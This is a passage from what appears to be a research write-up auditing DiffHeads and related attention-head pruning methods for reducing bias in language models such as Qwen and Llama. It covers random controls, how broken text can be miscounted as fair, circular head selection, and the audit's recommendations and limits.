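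| Model | Layer used for *v* | Unfairness before | Unfairness after | Change | Unclassifiable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Final | 0.762 | 0.775 | +0.013 | 0 of 80 |
| Qwen | Own | 0.762 | 0.873 | +0.111 | 1 of 80 |
| Llama | Own | 0.708 | 0.795 | +0.086 | 7 of 80 |
| Llama | Final | 0.708 | 0.582 | −0.127 | 25 of 80 |

Three of the four sets left unfairness about the same or increased it. The increase of 0.111 in Qwen was statistically significant, with eight answers changing from fair to unfair and none from unfair to fair. The only apparent improvement was a decrease of 0.127 in Llama, but 31% of the answers were unclassifiable. Alam had set a limit of 20% and therefore excluded this result.

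As a positive control, Alam pruned heads that score high only on fair answers. Both models were then less likely to decline to choose, so the set-up could detect an effect of pruning.

Han and colleagues also report that bias heads are concentrated in late layers. Alam found no such concentration in either model, with either reading of *v* and either of two versions of the labelling program. In most cases, the heads were in slightly earlier layers than chance would predict.

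### Ten random controls

As a control, Alam pruned ten random sets of ten heads in each model, choosing a random head from the same layer as each selected one. Pruning one of these sets broke Qwen, leaving 54 of 80 answers unclassifiable. The other nine produced unfairness rates from 0.641 to 1.000. In Llama, eight sets were usable, and their rates ranged from 0.603 to 0.886.

The rates after pruning the matching selected heads, 0.775 in Qwen and 0.795 in Llama, are well inside these ranges. A study with only one random control could reach opposite conclusions depending on which random set it used. In Qwen, pruning the selected heads would seem to reduce bias substantially compared with a random set that gives 1.000, but to do harm compared with one that gives 0.641.

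Removing either of two random sets of heads from Qwen significantly lowered unfairness, although Alam's abstract states that no set did so. The abstract's claim is true of the sets chosen for bias. Nine answers changed from unfair to fair with one random set and eight with the other, and none changed the other way. Almost all the answers were still classifiable. Pruning can therefore make a model pick a group less often even when the heads were not chosen for bias.

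### Broken text that scores as fair

If a study counts every answer that is not unfair as fair, damage to the model looks like reduced bias, because a model that writes nonsense doesn't pick a group. Alam made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

In an earlier test on 100 questions, the measured effect of pruning depended on how unclassified answers were counted. Qwen gave 98 unfair answers and 2 fair ones before pruning. After Alam pruned one random set of heads, it gave 80 unfair answers, 2 fair ones and 18 that the program could not classify. Counting the 18 as fair lowers the unfairness rate from 98% to 80%, while leaving them out gives 97.6%, almost no change. Many of the pruned model's answers contained errors such as "the the north". A check for broken text flagged 14 of the 19 answers that had stopped being unfair, compared with 20 of the other 81.

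Leaving out unclassifiable answers isn't always enough, because if pruning mainly breaks answers that would have been unfair, the rate of unfair answers among the rest still falls. Alam believes this happened in the Llama result with the apparent gain of 0.127. The evidence for broken text is less direct there, because the check for it flagged only one of the 80 answers. That check misses many kinds of damage, but some of the 25 unclassifiable answers may have been readable text that the labelling program failed to classify. Either way, the result is not good evidence that pruning reduced bias.

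The experiments on Attention Pruning include a more extreme case. Random pruning reduced the output of the small GPT-Neo model to meaningless text, and this gave the lowest bias score of any method, 0.168. A toxicity classifier gives such text low toxicity scores, whichever group the prompt mentions. Dasu and colleagues note this, and it is one reason their search also takes perplexity into account. When they searched for low bias alone, they got a version of the same model with a bias score of 0.196 and a perplexity of about 20 million. A ranking by bias score would have put both broken models ahead of the version they recommend, which scored 0.241.

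Random pruning had the best bias score in only one of the six models Zayed and colleagues tested, so broken text does not explain their results in general. But they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, and a model can do acceptably on that text and still respond poorly to the prompts used to measure bias. They saw less coherent answers to such prompts after random pruning and after pruning for bias alone, but they gave only a few examples and did not measure how often this happened.

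### A larger effect from the prompt

Pruning the selected heads did not change Qwen's unfairness rate on 61 questions about protected groups, but changing the prompt lowered it substantially. The rate was 0.967 with the persona, 0.180 without it, and 0.279 with an explicit instruction to be fair. Every answer under the two changed prompts was readable and classifiable.

This comparison favours the prompt, because the persona was there to provoke unfair answers and removing it removes their main cause. It does not show that a prompt can correct bias that a model displays without provocation. With a neutral prompt, only 5 of 60 direct answers were unfair, too few to score the heads reliably, so the method needed the persona. The heads it finds may therefore have more to do with obeying the persona than with stereotypes the model would express by itself.

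### Choosing and testing heads with the same measure

DiffHeads uses the same kind of label to choose heads and to test whether pruning them worked, so a consistent labeling error affects both steps, even if the test uses new questions. For example, if the judge wrongly labels short answers as unfair, the method will select heads that shorten answers, and removing them will improve the test score.

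The head score has a similar problem. Alam computes the reference direction *v* from the residual stream during the answer, and the heads contribute to that stream. So a head with a large output can score high partly because it helped determine *v*.

An earlier study, *Bias A-head?* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2023), was more careful about this. It scored heads by how much turning each one down slightly would reduce the model's score on SEAT, a test of how closely a model's internal vectors associate stereotyped words with women or men. In BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, masking the three highest-scoring heads lowered the SEAT score from 1.35 to 1.21. Masking three random heads gave 1.36, and masking the three lowest-scoring heads gave 1.39.

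Yang and colleagues had chosen the heads using SEAT, so they repeated the test with a different measure, which compares the probabilities of "she" and "he" in sentences about stereotyped traits and subjects. Masking the top 30 heads lowered bias in all three parts of this measure, for instance from 0.97 to 0.50 on associations with science and the arts. Masking the top ten clearly lowered it in only one part, and masking all 45 heads with positive scores increased it in another. The second measure gives the method some independent support, but it doesn't confirm the result for the top three heads because Yang and colleagues report it only for ten or more.

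### Which earlier studies the criticism reaches

Alam experimented only with DiffHeads, but some of the problems also affect other ways of choosing heads.

| Method | Answer length could distort the choice of heads | Bias is hard to separate from a group word | The same measure chooses and tests heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffHeads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FASP | No | No | Yes |
| Attention Pruning | No | No | Yes |
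| ROBIN | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Bias A-head?* | No | Yes | Partly |

FASP and Attention Pruning remove heads and measure how the bias score changes. They don't sort answers into fair and unfair sets, so they avoid DiffHeads' problem with length. But both methods can choose the wrong heads if the score falls because the text is broken. Their limits on perplexity reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

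Their random controls are also weaker than Alam's. Dasu and colleagues report only the best result from random pruning, which hides how much the results vary. Alam describes the control in FASP as a single estimate at one level of pruning. This seems unfair to Zayed and colleagues, who compared random pruning with FASP at several levels and used three random seeds. But they did not match the random heads to the selected ones by layer.

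ROBIN and *Bias A-head?* use pairs of texts or words that differ only in gender or race, which rules out length as an explanation but not the words themselves. A head may react differently to "he" and "she" because it tracks whom a pronoun refers to. Yang and colleagues tried to address this by swapping the group word in 500 sentences containing stereotypes, such as changing "women are emotional" to "men are emotional". The heads they had identified as biased gave the group word more attention in the stereotyped version, while the other heads showed no significant difference. But if a head attends more to words for women regardless of the stereotype, this test would wrongly count it as biased unless stereotypes about women and men were equally common in the sentences.

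Jahan acknowledges that a full test of ROBIN would need separate data for ranking heads, finding the directions to remove and measuring fairness.

In their study of price offers, Ma and colleagues chose heads by how much attention the heads gave to names, then tested whether the gap in offers had shrunk. Because these are different measures, the charge of circularity does not apply to their study. A range of random controls would still make the results easier to interpret.

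### What the audit recommends

Alam recommends that studies of this kind report three checks:

- a second set of head scores based on a rival explanation, such as length, for comparison with the bias scores;
- at least ten matched random sets of heads, reported as a range;
- a count of broken answers in the same test that measures bias, with a clear rule for how they enter the score.

A positive control should accompany these where the method allows one. Alam predicted before the experiment that the heads would track length and not the fairness label. That explanation failed, which led to a further recommendation. When a rival explanation fits the data, researchers should run an experiment that separates it from bias, because further correlations may all support the same wrong answer.

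Researchers also need to confirm that the software has removed the heads. Alam discarded two runs because the pruning code had silently turned off, which made the results look like a real finding of no effect. In later runs, the test began only after a check confirmed that pruning changed both the model's next-token probabilities and its text.

### Limits of the audit

Alam used 60 questions to find the heads, whereas Han and colleagues used 2,516. Alam might have found different heads with a larger set, though the scores were stable when Alam compared two halves of the answers. Both models ran in 4-bit form, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and nobody checked how this affects the scores of individual heads. The two models have 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

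The program's labels are another weak point. Only Alam checked them against human judgement, using 120 answers, and the two agreed on 86.7% of them. The program reads only the first 250 characters of an answer. Agreement was 90.7% for answers within that limit and 69.6% for longer ones. Pruning the selected heads roughly doubled the average answer length. Alam estimates that correcting for the labelling errors would make the pruned models look no fairer, and possibly less fair, but the estimate depends on very few long answers.

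Alam had to fill gaps in the description of DiffHeads. According to Alam, the paper does not specify how many heads to take from each list, is inconsistent about which tokens to average over, and gives a formula for the final set of heads that contradicts its own figure caption. Alam chose 20 heads per list and used at most the first 64 tokens of each answer, without checking these choices against the original code. A different reading might select heads whose removal does reduce unfairness.
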